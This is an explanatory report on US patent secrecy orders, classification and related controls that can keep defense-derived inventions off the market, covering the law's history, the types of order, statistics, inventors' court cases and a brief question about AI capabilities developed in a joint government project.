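# Secrecy orders and classification as barriers to commercializing defense-derived inventions

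## How can a government keep an invention off the market?

The United States uses two legal tools, secrecy orders and classification, to keep knowledge of military value from its enemies. A secrecy order, issued by the patent office, forbids disclosure of an invention in a patent application and withholds the patent. Classification formally marks information as secret, so that only people with a security clearance may see it. Either can also keep an invention off the market, because a company can seldom sell a product it is not allowed to describe. The firms with the most to lose are those that develop technology for the armed forces and want to sell a version of it to other customers.

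### Patents, contractors and spinoffs

An inventor who obtains a patent publishes how the invention works, and in return nobody else may make, use or sell it for some years without permission. The U.S. Supreme Court called this exchange a "carefully crafted bargain" in *Pfaff v. Wells Electronics Inc* (1998). The monopoly lasted 17 years when the House Committee on Government Operations examined the system in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980); today it generally runs for 20 years from the filing date. The patent office at first holds an application in confidence, but the applicant is ordinarily free to show the invention to anyone. A secrecy order suspends the bargain by withholding both the published description and the monopoly.

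A defense contractor is a company, university or other body that the Department of Defense pays for goods or services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department committed $445 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2024, more than all other federal agencies combined, and five firms, led by Lockheed Martin, received 30% of it. Those firms subcontract part of the work.

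Contractors want to sell spinoffs, commercial products that draw on work done for a government program, because military demand can support a technology in its early years and then level off. The laser, whose history Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) tell in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, is a good example. Three military bodies paid competing teams to build the first one, and Hughes Research Laboratories, a military contractor, demonstrated it in May 1960. Civilian buyers were slow to appear, and the Department of Defense still accounted for 63.4% of laser purchases in 1969. When growth in military purchases slowed in the early 1970s, companies turned their research toward civilian uses, and by the 1980s lasers were in supermarket scanners and optical disc players. If the government had kept the underlying work secret, the civilian market would have developed later or gone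 to someone else.

The same economists matched $2.3 trillion of federal contracts to 4,323 manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015. Contracts led firms to publish more scientific papers but had no measurable effect on their patents. One of the three explanations they offer is that the government may restrict patenting for fear of disclosure. The data do not support this explanation over the other two, one of which is that a firm with a guaranteed buyer has less need of a patent.

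### Four levers

A secrecy order begins with a patent application. If the head of an interested government agency judges that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must impose the order, according to the US patent office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The order binds the applicant, even a private inventor who never took public money. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Invention Secrecy*, counts 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024.

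Under the uniform system in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official classifies information after deciding that its release would damage national security. Classification binds people who receive the information from the government or produce it on the government's behalf, including contractors, but generally not an outsider who works out the same thing independently. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information that is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private scientist, as the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes.

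Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software and technical data to foreigners. They cover items on the government's control lists and apply to anyone who wants to send those items abroad, whoever paid for the research. A firm may still sell to American customers, but the controls can also affect activity inside the United States. The National Research Council describes how officials restricted academic research at open scientific meetings there, reasoning that foreigners with access to the data might take it abroad.

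Contract terms bind only the firm that signs them, and the parties decide what triggers them. A common clause gives the agency a right to review research before publication. In 1950 the armed services' purchasing rules went further and let them forbid a contractor to file a patent application on matter classified secret or higher. Contractors objected that they would lose their filing date and possibly the patent. Captain George Robillard, the Navy's patent counsel, told Congress that the services had used the power in only a limited number of cases. He also described a milder method, which he called "a legal shenanigan". A willing contractor would sign its title over to the government, with a clause returning it on declassification, and the patent office would then suspend work on the application for three years because the government owned it.

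### Owning an invention and being free to sell it

Of these arrangements, only Robillard's device transferred ownership, and it did so nominally and temporarily. Under the others, the owner keeps title. Title determines who may license the invention and who may sue over it, but not whether the owner may use it, sell it or describe it to a customer. Even an ordinary patent gives its holder only the right to exclude others, and the holder may still need the government's permission to sell.

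A secrecy order can remain in force after the invention itself is declassified, as happened to the Conductron Corporation of Ann Arbor, Michigan. Conductron made ferrite tiles that absorbed radar waves, for use in the F-111 military aircraft. In November 1963 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on the company's application. The tiles themselves were classified "Confidential", apparently because laboratory analysis of one could have revealed how it weakened a radar signal. Conductron could still supply the Air Force. In June 1970 it wrote to the Air Force that the tiles would be ideal for certain commercial uses, mostly in antenna design and in anechoic chambers (test rooms with echo-absorbing walls), but that it could not tell most engineers in government or industry that the material existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order stayed in place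 until February 1975, more than four years later. The patent issued in 1976 to McDonnell Douglas, which had by then bought Conductron.

Some firms, however, do good business without a patent. In December 1943 an official of the Petroleum Administration for War observed that many owners of inventions under secrecy orders were licensing them and presumably collecting royalties. The 17-year term would begin only when the patent issued, so the order in effect lengthened the monopoly. The House Committee on Government Operations thought this helped to explain why large companies put up with the system. The delay benefits only firms with customers who are allowed to know about the invention. An inventor whose buyers are all in the open market gains nothing from a longer monopoly if the order bars him from discussing the invention with them.

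Selling a product carries different risks from publishing its recipe. During the Second World War the Navy developed a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months, when fouling had previously forced them into dock every six months. Robillard testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy him to analyze and copy it in any reasonable time. He said a patent application for the same paint would still deserve a secrecy order because it "is a book which tells the complete story". The government could therefore have allowed sales of the paint and kept only the application secret. It could not do the same with Conductron's tiles, because a customer with a laboratory might have discovered the secret by analyzing one.

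### From a wartime power to a permanent one

The U.S. Congress first gave the Commissioner of Patents the power to keep inventions secret on October 6, 1917, six months after the country entered the First World War. He could use it only while the United States was at war, and no order could outlast the war. An inventor who published anyway, or who applied for a foreign patent without consent, risked losing the application. An inventor who obeyed could sue for payment only if he had offered the invention to the government and eventually received his patent, and he was owed payment only from the time the government began using the invention. The standard for suppression was low from the start. In December 1917 John Franklin Fort of the Federal Trade Commission told President Wilson that he had an understanding with the Commissioner, who would act on a suggestion from Fort or Interior Secretary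 Franklin Lane and would himself suppress any doubtful application that might help the enemy (Fort, 1917, *John F. Fort to Woodrow Wilson*).

On July 1, 1940, with Europe at war and the United States still neutral, Congress allowed the Commissioner to withhold patents in peacetime as well as in war, for as long as he thought the national interest required. The change was set to expire after two years, but in 1942 Congress extended it for the duration of the war.

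The military knew the new law had gaps. A February 1941 paper in the files of the board that advised the patent office on secrecy listed three ways an applicant could get around the law before an order arrived: filing abroad, sending a description abroad, or publishing at home. That August Congress required a license for foreign filing and set a penalty of up to $10,000 or two years in prison for knowing violations of an order. Nobody found a way to stop publication at home short of "complete censorship", as the paper called it.

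After Pearl Harbor, the board's policy was to impose a secrecy order whenever it was in doubt, and the number in force rose from 727 in mid-December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944. The Secretary of Commerce wrote in September 1945 that most of these inventions had commercial uses, and the Commissioner agreed with the defense agencies to release those they no longer needed to keep secret. A general rescission that November lifted 6,575 orders, and 799 remained at the end of the year.

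Defense officials began seeking a lasting law almost at once. One early attempt, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1726* (1947), went to committee and did not pass. In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Three weeks later, the patent board told the heads of military intelligence that a peacetime secrecy law had "Urgent" priority in the Defense Department's program.

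The existing power was also temporary. It depended on a state of war that still existed in law, although the fighting had ended in 1945, and peace treaties with Japan and Germany would end it. Marx Leva, an assistant secretary of defense, forwarded a draft bill with a proposed letter to Congress stating that once the temporary law expired, access to patented technical advances would be almost unrestricted. The draft bill also added compensation for inventors harmed by the secrecy order itself, not only for the government's use of their inventions.

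At the House hearing in August 1951, Ray Harris, a Munitions Board patent adviser, gave a reason for the bill beyond the deadline, saying that "the inventions with which you fight the next war are made during peacetime". The House Judiciary Committee repeated the point in its report. Even the American Patent Law Association, whose witness called peacetime secrecy "a drastic thing", did not oppose the bill in principle. The dispute was over how long secrecy orders should last. M. O. Hayes, patent counsel at the Office of Naval Research, wanted to remove the rule that an order expired after a year unless the agency renewed it, because 3,000 orders would require 250 reviews a month and the wartime board had never had the staff for that work. The association wanted to keep the limit so that inventors could exploit their work in peacetime.

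In the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Truman signed on February 1, 1952, Congress kept the one-year limit on secrecy orders but added a clause that made it largely ineffective. Orders in effect or issued during a national emergency would last until six months after the emergency ended, and Truman had declared one in December 1950, during the Korean War. That emergency continued for a quarter of a century after the war, so orders could stand without annual renewal until March 1979.

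The Act also distinguished inventions in which the government has a property interest from those in which it has none. A property interest means ownership or some lesser right, which the government usually has because it paid for the work. The Act left unclear whether a nonexclusive license under a contract would count. Roland Anderson, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission's patent branch, had raised the question, and the subcommittee's counsel told him that the answer would be in the committee's report. It was not, and the question was still open in 1980. The answer mattered to contractors because a contract can leave the firm with title and the government with only such a license.

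The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that Congress had never stated a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime. That seems a little harsh, given Harris's argument, which the Judiciary Committee endorsed. But Congress hardly weighed that argument against the harm to inventors and their customers. The 1950 hearing on the earlier bill lasted 65 minutes and had one witness, from the Navy. The House passed the final bill without debate in October 1951.

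### Advanced AI

The contractors may soon be AI companies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum from President Trump called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. It also directed the agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Suppose several states went further and set up a joint project, an AI development program that they fund and govern together, with private firms as contractors. Those firms would probably already sell their own AI products, and each might come away with project-derived capabilities, AI abilities that it has because of the project. These could sit in model weights (the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run a model), in training methods, or only in what its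 engineers remember. If a firm never applied for a patent, there would be no application to put under a secrecy order, and export controls would not stop the firm from selling in its home market. Could the states use classification and contract terms, along with whatever secrecy orders and export controls add, to keep the capabilities they had paid for out of the firms' own products?

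## How does a patent secrecy order work?

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (sections 181 to 188) governs secrecy orders. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens applications for military importance and passes some to defense agencies, which decide whether to ask for an order.

### Screening and referral

Twenty-five of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do the first check alongside their other duties, spending little more than two minutes on each application, according to a court motion by two federal unions described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The unions wanted the work to look minor because the Trump administration had cited national security as its reason for excluding examiners from collective bargaining. At about 600,000 applications a year, two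 minutes each adds up to about 800 hours per examiner, a substantial part of a working year, but it is still very little time to judge a technical document.

Some applications skip this check. Government agencies review the applications they own, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act* (1991), and the patent office assumes a government interest when an application has security markings. The office also normally excludes inventions made entirely abroad from the check. For the rest, the examiner decides only whether a defense agency should review the application.

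The Defense Department's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) then circulates applications to the armed services and defense agencies through an online case system and returns their combined recommendation to the patent office, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*. The Department of Energy also reviews applications, and presidents and Congress have given other bodies the same power. The Justice Department gained it in 1953 and by 1980 had requested only three orders, all on inventions developed within the FBI. Everyone who reads a private application under these powers must sign a dated acknowledgment for the file.

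Under the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of its manual for examiners, the office will not publish an application under security review until six months after filing or three months after referral, whichever is later. The office must impose any order that an agency requests, so the House Committee on Government Operations wrote in 1980 that the office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office could do little more than try to persuade the agency that somebody had already published the invention.

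### The category list

Examiners compare applications with the Patent Security Category Review List, a catalogue of sensitive subjects that the Defense Department supplies. In 1991 they were still using the January 1971 edition, which had 24 pages, 21 technology groups and only five pages of later revisions. A secret list of about 500 pages, covering militarily critical technologies, supplemented it.

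The researcher Michael Ravnitzky obtained the 1971 edition of the list, which is now public. Most of its entries are predictable, such as chemical warfare agents and self-sealing fuel tanks for aircraft. Others could surprise a civilian inventor. The Federation of American Scientists points to solar generators more than 20% efficient and energy converters with efficiencies "in excess of 70-80%". Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, adds inflatable boats and rafts, noise devices for psychological warfare, and a catch-all entry for any weapons system with a component that "would bring about a unique result or results". A place on the list led only to a referral, so these entries do not prove that any agency suppressed a solar panel or a raft, but they do show that inventions far removed from weapons could be sent to defense reviewers.

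Nobody outside the system can tell how much of this still applies, because the government blacked out everything except the group headings when it released a version of the list from May 2009. Those headings, which include "Vehicles" and "Power Supply", match the ones from 1971. Nestor thinks the secrecy is excessive. She notes that in 2008 the United Kingdom released a similar list with few redactions, including entries as plain as "amphibious equipment", and that the two countries honor each other's secrecy orders. Her comparison assumes that the American list covers similar subjects, which is likely, but she cannot check. The usual defense of redaction is that an adversary could combine harmless-looking entries to learn where the military thinks it is weak. That worry is reasonable for the detailed entries but harder to apply to a phrase like "amphibious equipment".

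In April 2012 the patent office asked for public comment on whether to withhold patents whose publication would harm the country's economic security, a category that could include almost any valuable invention.

### "Might" and "would"

The legal test for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the head of the interested agency need only think that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If it doesn't, the Commissioner must first think that publication might be detrimental and open the application to the defense agencies. One of those agencies must then conclude that publication "would be detrimental".

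On paper, a private inventor has more protection than a contractor whose research the government paid for, but the difference seems small in practice because both tests depend on an official's opinion. The House committee thought even "would be detrimental" was a looser standard than the one then used for classifying documents, which required that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. It also found that agency heads had delegated the decision far down the military and civilian ranks. The patent office's current rule uses the word "would" for every order, regardless of who has an interest in the invention.

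The agencies had also failed to keep the two groups clearly separate. The committee said that when a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation held an interest in an invention, only that agency could request a secrecy order under the Act. The patent office had nonetheless been sending applications for such inventions to the defense agencies. As civilian agencies paid for more basic research, this practice exposed more inventions to military review than Congress had provided for.

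A contractor with a classified invention often has to request a secrecy order itself. If its patent application bears classification markings, the patent office sets a deadline. By then the firm must have had the application declassified, obtained a secrecy order, or shown that it tried in good faith to get one from the relevant agency. Otherwise it loses the application. For these contractors, the order mostly adds a patent rule to an existing restriction and preserves their place in line for a patent.

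### What each type of order permits

The Commissioner can impose three types of order, and a firm's chances of selling its invention depend heavily on which one it gets. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (June 1991), a patent office paper, describes all three, and the current manual uses the same scheme.

A Type 1 order covers unclassified technical data with military or space uses that the owner could not lawfully export without approval. It withholds the patent but lets the owner disclose the invention for "legitimate business purposes", including making and selling the product in the United States and, with any required export license, selling it abroad. The owner must tell everyone involved about the order. According to the 1991 paper, complying with a Type 1 order means complying with the export rules, and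 an export license authorizes a disclosure without further permission from the patent office. However, the owner has no patent to enforce, so it cannot stop competitors from copying what it sells.

A Type 2 order covers data that the government has classified, or could classify, when the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department, as most defense contracts require. The owner must handle the application like any other classified document and may show it only to people the security rules allow. The owner can therefore sell to the government and to cleared contractors, but hardly to anyone else. The 1991 paper acknowledged practical problems with these orders. The orders gave a classification level without identifying the sensitive passages, so the holder had to treat every page as secret. Reviewers sometimes chose Type 2 because the patent attorney had a clearance, even though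 neither the inventor nor the owner took part in the security program.

A Type 3 order covers equally sensitive data whose owner has no security agreement, and agencies outside the Defense Department also use it. It forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent. A lone inventor can face a stricter ban than a large contractor with the same idea, because the contractor may talk to cleared colleagues and customers. Reviewers treat the inventor more strictly because he or she may have no safe and no knowledge of security procedures. The patent office often attaches a standard permit, called Permit A, that relaxes the ban under stated conditions.

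The Defense Department based the Type 1 order on a power Congress gave it in the 1980s to withhold certain unclassified data in its possession or under its control. The department has used the same procedure for private applications. One of the two papers from 1991 says that merely possessing data does not bring it under the rule. The other argues that every patent application is under the department's control because the department has authority to review it, which is a very broad reading of "control". Still, a firm with civilian customers may welcome that reading if the alternative is a Type 3 order. If Type 1 orders had existed in 1970, the Air Force could have moved Conductron's application to one when it declassified the radar-absorbing tiles, and the company could have described the tiles to American antenna makers.

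### Working under an order

An order covers the invention as well as the document that describes it. It also covers any other application the owner has filed or later files that discloses a significant part of the same subject matter. Nobody may reveal unpublished details to a person who did not already know of the invention, not even to the firm's own employees unless the order permits it. If an American in the United States already knows, the firm must promptly warn that person about the order and the penalties. If a foreigner knows, the firm must say nothing to that person and report the disclosure to the patent office, presumably to avoid revealing to a foreign government which idea the United States considers important.

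The patent office continues to examine an application under a secrecy order, and the applicant must keep responding to the office. If the examiner finds the invention patentable, the office notifies the applicant and the agency, then suspends the application until the order ends. The office will not normally hear an appeal against a rejection while the order is in force. It also does not forward applications filed under the international patent treaty. If the order outlasts the treaty's time limit, the international application lapses, although the applicant can take steps to save the American filing date.

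An owner who needs to tell someone about the invention can petition for a permit or for a modification of the order. The petition must explain the purpose of the disclosure and give details of any security clearance the recipient holds. A company that makes the same kind of disclosure repeatedly can ask for a general permit. The patent office forwards all these requests to the agency that sought the order, which decides. In some cases the owner can have the order lifted by deleting the sensitive passage from the application, as long as the rest still explains how to make and use the invention.

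Few owners seem to petition for relief from a secrecy order. In its 2025 notice, the USPTO estimated that it would receive about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order and five to rescind one, although more than 6,000 orders were in force. Many owners may be contractors or government agencies that don't want to publish, and those under Type 1 orders can already do most of what they want. Others may have concluded that a petition is hopeless. The estimates do not show how many owners fall into each group. Inventors can also challenge an order formally, including by appealing to the Secretary of Commerce, but these routes have problems too.

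The criminal penalties for willful disclosure are still those of 1941, a fine of at most $10,000 and two years in prison. The civil penalty may hurt a company more. The Commissioner can hold the invention abandoned as of the date of the violation, and the owner then loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention, including any claim for compensation.

### Renewal and release

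An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it any number of times if it determines each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. The U.S. Code still contains exceptions for national emergencies and for war. In wartime, an order continues until a year after hostilities end.

Agencies may not look closely at each renewal. In fiscal 2017, 28 orders were rescinded out of more than 5,600 in force when the year began, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that Gerald Ross applied in October 1977 for a patent on a way to defeat radar jamming and received it in June 2014. Such an invention may well have stayed sensitive for a long time, so his case alone does not prove neglect. In 1980, however, Defense Department witnesses described two Air Force applications so sensitive that the patent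 office kept them sealed even from examiners with clearances. The chairman of the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, which then coordinated the department's requests for secrecy orders, said the orders on these applications were renewed automatically, without review.

Lifting a secrecy order does not always lead to a patent. Agencies lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018, and when the Federation of American Scientists later asked about patents on those inventions, the patent office said it had no record of any. Its lists for 2014 and 2015 contain six and three patents, respectively. An owner may well decide that a technology several decades old is no longer worth the fees. If the information is separately classified, the owner must still wait for express notice of declassification after the order ends.

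### Filing abroad, or not filing at all

The foreign-filing license, which Congress introduced in 1941, keeps inventors from avoiding a secrecy order by applying for a patent in another country first. For an invention made in the United States, section 184 of the U.S. Code forbids a foreign application until six months after an American one, unless the Commissioner grants a license. Someone who files abroad without a required license can lose the right to an American patent, though the law makes some allowance for honest mistakes. A willful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order.

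For most applicants this is a formality. The patent office treats every American application as a request for a license, and it expects nearly 7,000 petitions a year from people who want a quick license without filing in the United States first. If no agency has obtained a secrecy order within the six-month limit, the applicant may file abroad without a license. In January 1980 the office had about 27,000 applications waiting for security screening, a backlog of about 64 working days, and every day of delay left the defense agencies less time to object.

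If an inventor doesn't apply for a patent anywhere, the Commissioner has no application on which to impose a secrecy order. In 1979, after a dispute over orders on cryptographic inventions, the director of the National Security Agency acknowledged that if the inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". A firm can also keep its method as a trade secret and sell the product, unless another restriction prevents it. This works best when a buyer cannot discover the method by examining the product, as with the Navy's wartime paint. However, an inventor who must explain the idea to investors or customers would have no patent to stop them from using it.

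Even inventors who want a patent can sometimes publish first. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose main changes took effect in 2013, made secrecy orders less effective by widening the exceptions for inventors who disclose an invention and file within a year. An early disclosure can also prevent a rival's later publication from counting against the application, which gives some inventors a reason to publish before the government has seen the invention. Nestor concedes that China and some European countries are much stricter about earlier disclosures. A company that wants patents worldwide will therefore usually file before disclosing its invention, and the gap she identifies probably matters most for careless inventors and those interested only in the American market.

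The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing atomic energy or special nuclear material, such as plutonium, to describe it to the Department of Energy within 180 days, unless a patent application already does so. This shows that Congress can require inventors to disclose their work to the government even if they don't seek a patent, but the invention secrecy law imposes no such duty in other fields.

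The patent office told the House committee that a secrecy order continues to cover the subject matter even if the applicant abandons the application, so a firm with doubts about the system has to settle them before it applies. The committee objected that the defense agencies took the opposite view when money was at stake, maintaining that an invention had no recognizable value until the office found it patentable.

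### How many orders are there?

About 3,400 secrecy orders were in force in the summer of 1951, shortly before Congress passed the permanent law, and 6,149 at the end of 1958. The total then moved between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. By 1980, the first full year in which agencies had to renew each order annually, it had fallen to around 3,500. The timing suggests that agencies dropped some orders when keeping them took effort. Despite the annual reviews, the total rose again to 5,909 by 1993, and it was 5,135 in 2010.

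The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures for recent fiscal years, which end on September 30.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in effect at year's end | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| New orders | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| Orders rescinded | 8 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
| New Type 1 (export control) | 34 | 36 | 56 | 84 | 145 |
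| New Type 2 (classified) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 103 |
| New Type 3 (general) | 4 | 21 | 26 | 26 | 102 |
| New orders from outside the Defense Department | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| New John Doe orders | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

The growth in new orders up to 2023 was a return to an ordinary level after a lull. Agencies obtained 143 new orders in fiscal 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 132 in 2017, and 125 in 2023. The 356 new orders in 2024 were well above that range, but still amounted to about six for every 10,000 applications. The unions' court motion put the usual number at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but not the two years before the motion.

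The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders in 2024 and the Air Force 113. DTSA accounted for 46, the Army for 12, NASA and the Defense Department's research agency DARPA together for five, the National Security Agency for two and the Department of Energy for one. The other nine were of foreign origin. Type 1 orders, which let a firm sell in the United States, fell from two-thirds of new orders in 2023 to about two-fifths in 2024, as agencies asked for many more of the stricter kinds.

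The patent office's table gives no reason for the jump. A change in administration may explain part of it, since DTSA had sponsored only three orders in the previous four years and the table had shown none of foreign origin. But the Navy and the Air Force accounted for 183 of the 231 additional orders. They may have been clearing a backlog, filing more classified applications of their own, or taking a broader view of what is sensitive. The totals would be the same in each case, and only the last would mean that the government had become more willing to suppress inventions.

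The patent office's table stops at 2024, but two unofficial sources suggest that the surge did not last. *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video from February 2026, gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. The web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 rescinded. These figures are consistent with the official total for 2024, but the page is dated before fiscal 2025 began, so its numbers deserve some caution.

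John Doe orders, named in the shoptalk of the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, matter most for private invention because they apply to work in which the government has no property interest. There were 49 in fiscal 2016. They made up 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, and 76 of 674, or about one in nine, from 2020 to 2024. Some of the inventors could still sell their products under Type 1 orders. At least 10 of the 21 John Doe orders in 2020 must have been Type 1, since agencies obtained only 11 orders of all other types that year.

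The zero for 2024 is puzzling because the 1991 paper described Type 3 orders as meant for inventions in which the government had no known property interest, and there were 102 of them. Under the current manual, however, Type 3 applies when there is no security agreement, so some of these orders may cover government-funded work at universities or small firms. Others may cover agencies' own inventions, since an agency has no security agreement with itself. The John Doe column may also not have been filled in properly, which is more plausible because it shows only one order for 2022, between years with 29 and 25.

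Even accurate totals of secrecy orders would be a poor measure of lost sales. An order on a missile component with one possible buyer counts the same as an order on an efficient solar cell. The totals combine inventions that their owners wanted to sell with those that a contractor or the Navy was content to keep secret. They also leave out firms that chose not to apply for a patent because of the risk of an order.

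## Can an inventor challenge a secrecy order or be paid for it?

An inventor under a secrecy order can petition the patent office to lift it and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The inventor can also seek compensation for the damage the order causes by filing a claim against the agency that requested it, but getting paid usually requires a lawsuit as well. Few inventors have challenged an order or sought compensation, and private inventors have rarely received any money.

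### Asking for release

The law lets an inventor appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce, but the patent office's rules require the inventor to petition the Commissioner first and be refused. The House Committee on Government Operations noted in a 1980 report that Congress had struck a similar requirement from the bill in August 1951. The committee thought the rules raised "serious questions of due process". Rene Tegtmeyer, an assistant commissioner, defended the extra step by saying the people who knew most about a case would decide it promptly and cheaply.

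Those people mostly work for the agency that wanted the order. As Nestor notes, the inventor may not know why the government singled out the application, which makes it hard to argue for release. Until April 1980 the standard form did not name the agency. David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was under an order for about a year from March 1956, and at 102 he still did not know who had asked for it.

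Between 1958 and 1980, three appeals against secrecy orders reached the Commerce Department, and each time the patent office rescinded the order before the Secretary decided. The inventors presumably got what they wanted, but no Secretary had to say what would justify an order. The patent office freed more inventions by informally persuading agencies to withdraw their orders. In fiscal 1979, agencies withdrew 15 orders this way without any petition from the applicants.

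### The claim for compensation

Section 183 of the patent law allows compensation for damage caused by the order itself and for the government's use of an invention that it learned about through the application. In *Hornback v. United States* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set out two routes to payment. In the first, the inventor can apply to the agency once the patent office gives notice that it would grant a patent if not for the order, and until six years after the patent issues. An inventor who is dissatisfied with the agency's answer can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, or in the federal district court where the inventor lives. In the second, the inventor can sue without applying to the agency, but only after the patent issues and only in the Court of Federal Claims. No patent can issue while the agency keeps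 renewing the order, so until then the inventor has only the first route.

Under the U.S. Code's *Right to compensation*, if the agency and the inventor cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. This helps only if the agency thinks it owes something. The defense agencies told the House committee's staff that they paid nothing for the order itself when the government was the only intended customer and had not used the invention, because they believed such an invention had no market from which to estimate its value.

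The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Another five were in court, one had led to a private relief bill in Congress, and the rest were pending.

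The small number of claims does not by itself show that the remedy fails, because most orders cover work by agencies or their contractors, who may have lost nothing. But many more owners were eligible to claim than ever did. In September 1979 the patent office had 2,604 notices outstanding on inventions that would have received patents without an order.

### Proving sales that never happened

James Constant invented a way of encoding radar signals to identify vehicles. He applied for a patent in September 1969, and the patent office imposed a secrecy order the following May, according to the U.S. Court of Claims (1980). He petitioned for its removal five days later. The order did not delay his patent, and the government disputed whether he could claim compensation. The court held that he could if he proved that the order had caused him a loss.

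In 1982 the court rejected his claim in full because it rested on his own testimony. He had no evidence that the companies he named as likely customers wanted his system, or that the order had kept them from buying it. The court also noted that he had never asked for permission to describe the invention to those companies.

Later courts have required the same proof of actual damage, a standard the Court of Claims took from the 1951 hearings on the bill. One example is *Weiss v. United States* (2001), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Richard Weiss had invented "smart wing skins" that supply information in real time, and the patent office twice put his invention under a secrecy order. The judge found evidence of a "bright idea" but not of a "valuable idea", because Weiss could not identify any past or present licensee or customer.

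James Linick, a semi-retired engineer who designed munitions that correct their course in flight, had sold two patents to the Swedish arms maker Bofors for $2 million in 1995. Starting in August 2002, the patent office put three of his later applications under secrecy orders. The Army did not want the inventions itself but thought they could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Linick claimed $2.5 million, arguing that he would have sold the new inventions the same way he sold the earlier ones, by showing buyers his applications. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims awarded him nothing after a three-day trial in *Linick v. USA* (2012).

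Much of the evidence was against him. Between 1997 and 2002, when he was free to talk, he had approached the Army, Lockheed Martin and two German firms, among others, and nobody had shown lasting interest. His later meetings with foreign officials failed for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. In Japan, he and the officials didn't share a language well enough to discuss the technology, and the Thai officers wanted him to teach.

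But the court also held it against Linick that no foreign government had written to say it had declined because of the order. A buyer who has heard only an outline of an invention has little reason to write such a letter. Linick said he could not build relationships without disclosing details, or ask for permission to disclose them without a relationship. The court replied that he could not "have it both ways". The House committee had taken this difficulty more seriously in 1980, when it asked how a stranger could learn enough about a secret invention to want a permit to see it.

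To be paid for a secrecy order, an inventor probably needs a customer who was ready to buy before the order arrived. Moore said he had two. He testified that the United Mine Workers had been interested in financing production of his explosive but lost interest when the order came, and his lawyer described a Baltimore group that had planned to build a plant. But the government held some of the best evidence of the explosive's worth. The Navy took 20 pounds of it for testing in 1948 and classified the report, and Moore did not learn for 19 years that the test had gone well. His lawsuit, still undecided in 1980, was over the government's alleged use of the invention, and he made no claim under the secrecy law.

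An inventor seeking compensation needs evidence that the secrecy order caused damage. Alton Hornback of San Diego applied in April 1986 for a patent on a missile guidance system, and the patent office imposed a secrecy order in August 1987 at the Air Force's request. The Air Force rejected his claim for compensation a year later. The district court then ruled against him without a trial because he had not produced enough evidence of damage to warrant one. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed the ruling and agreed that he could not sue separately under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes, because section 183 was his only remedy for damage from the order.

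In December 1995 an Air Force patent attorney wrote to Hornback that the service had cleared his application, except for a reference to a classified naval project. But the secrecy order remained until April 1999, and the patent issued in June 2000. Hornback argued that the government must have declassified his work and then taken it again. In *Hornback v. United States* (2005), the same court counted nine earlier suits and held that he had already lost this argument in a case where the judges had explained that only the Commissioner can rescind an order. The Air Force's clearance had no legal effect until the patent office acted on it. None of these rulings awarded him any money.

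### Payment for government use

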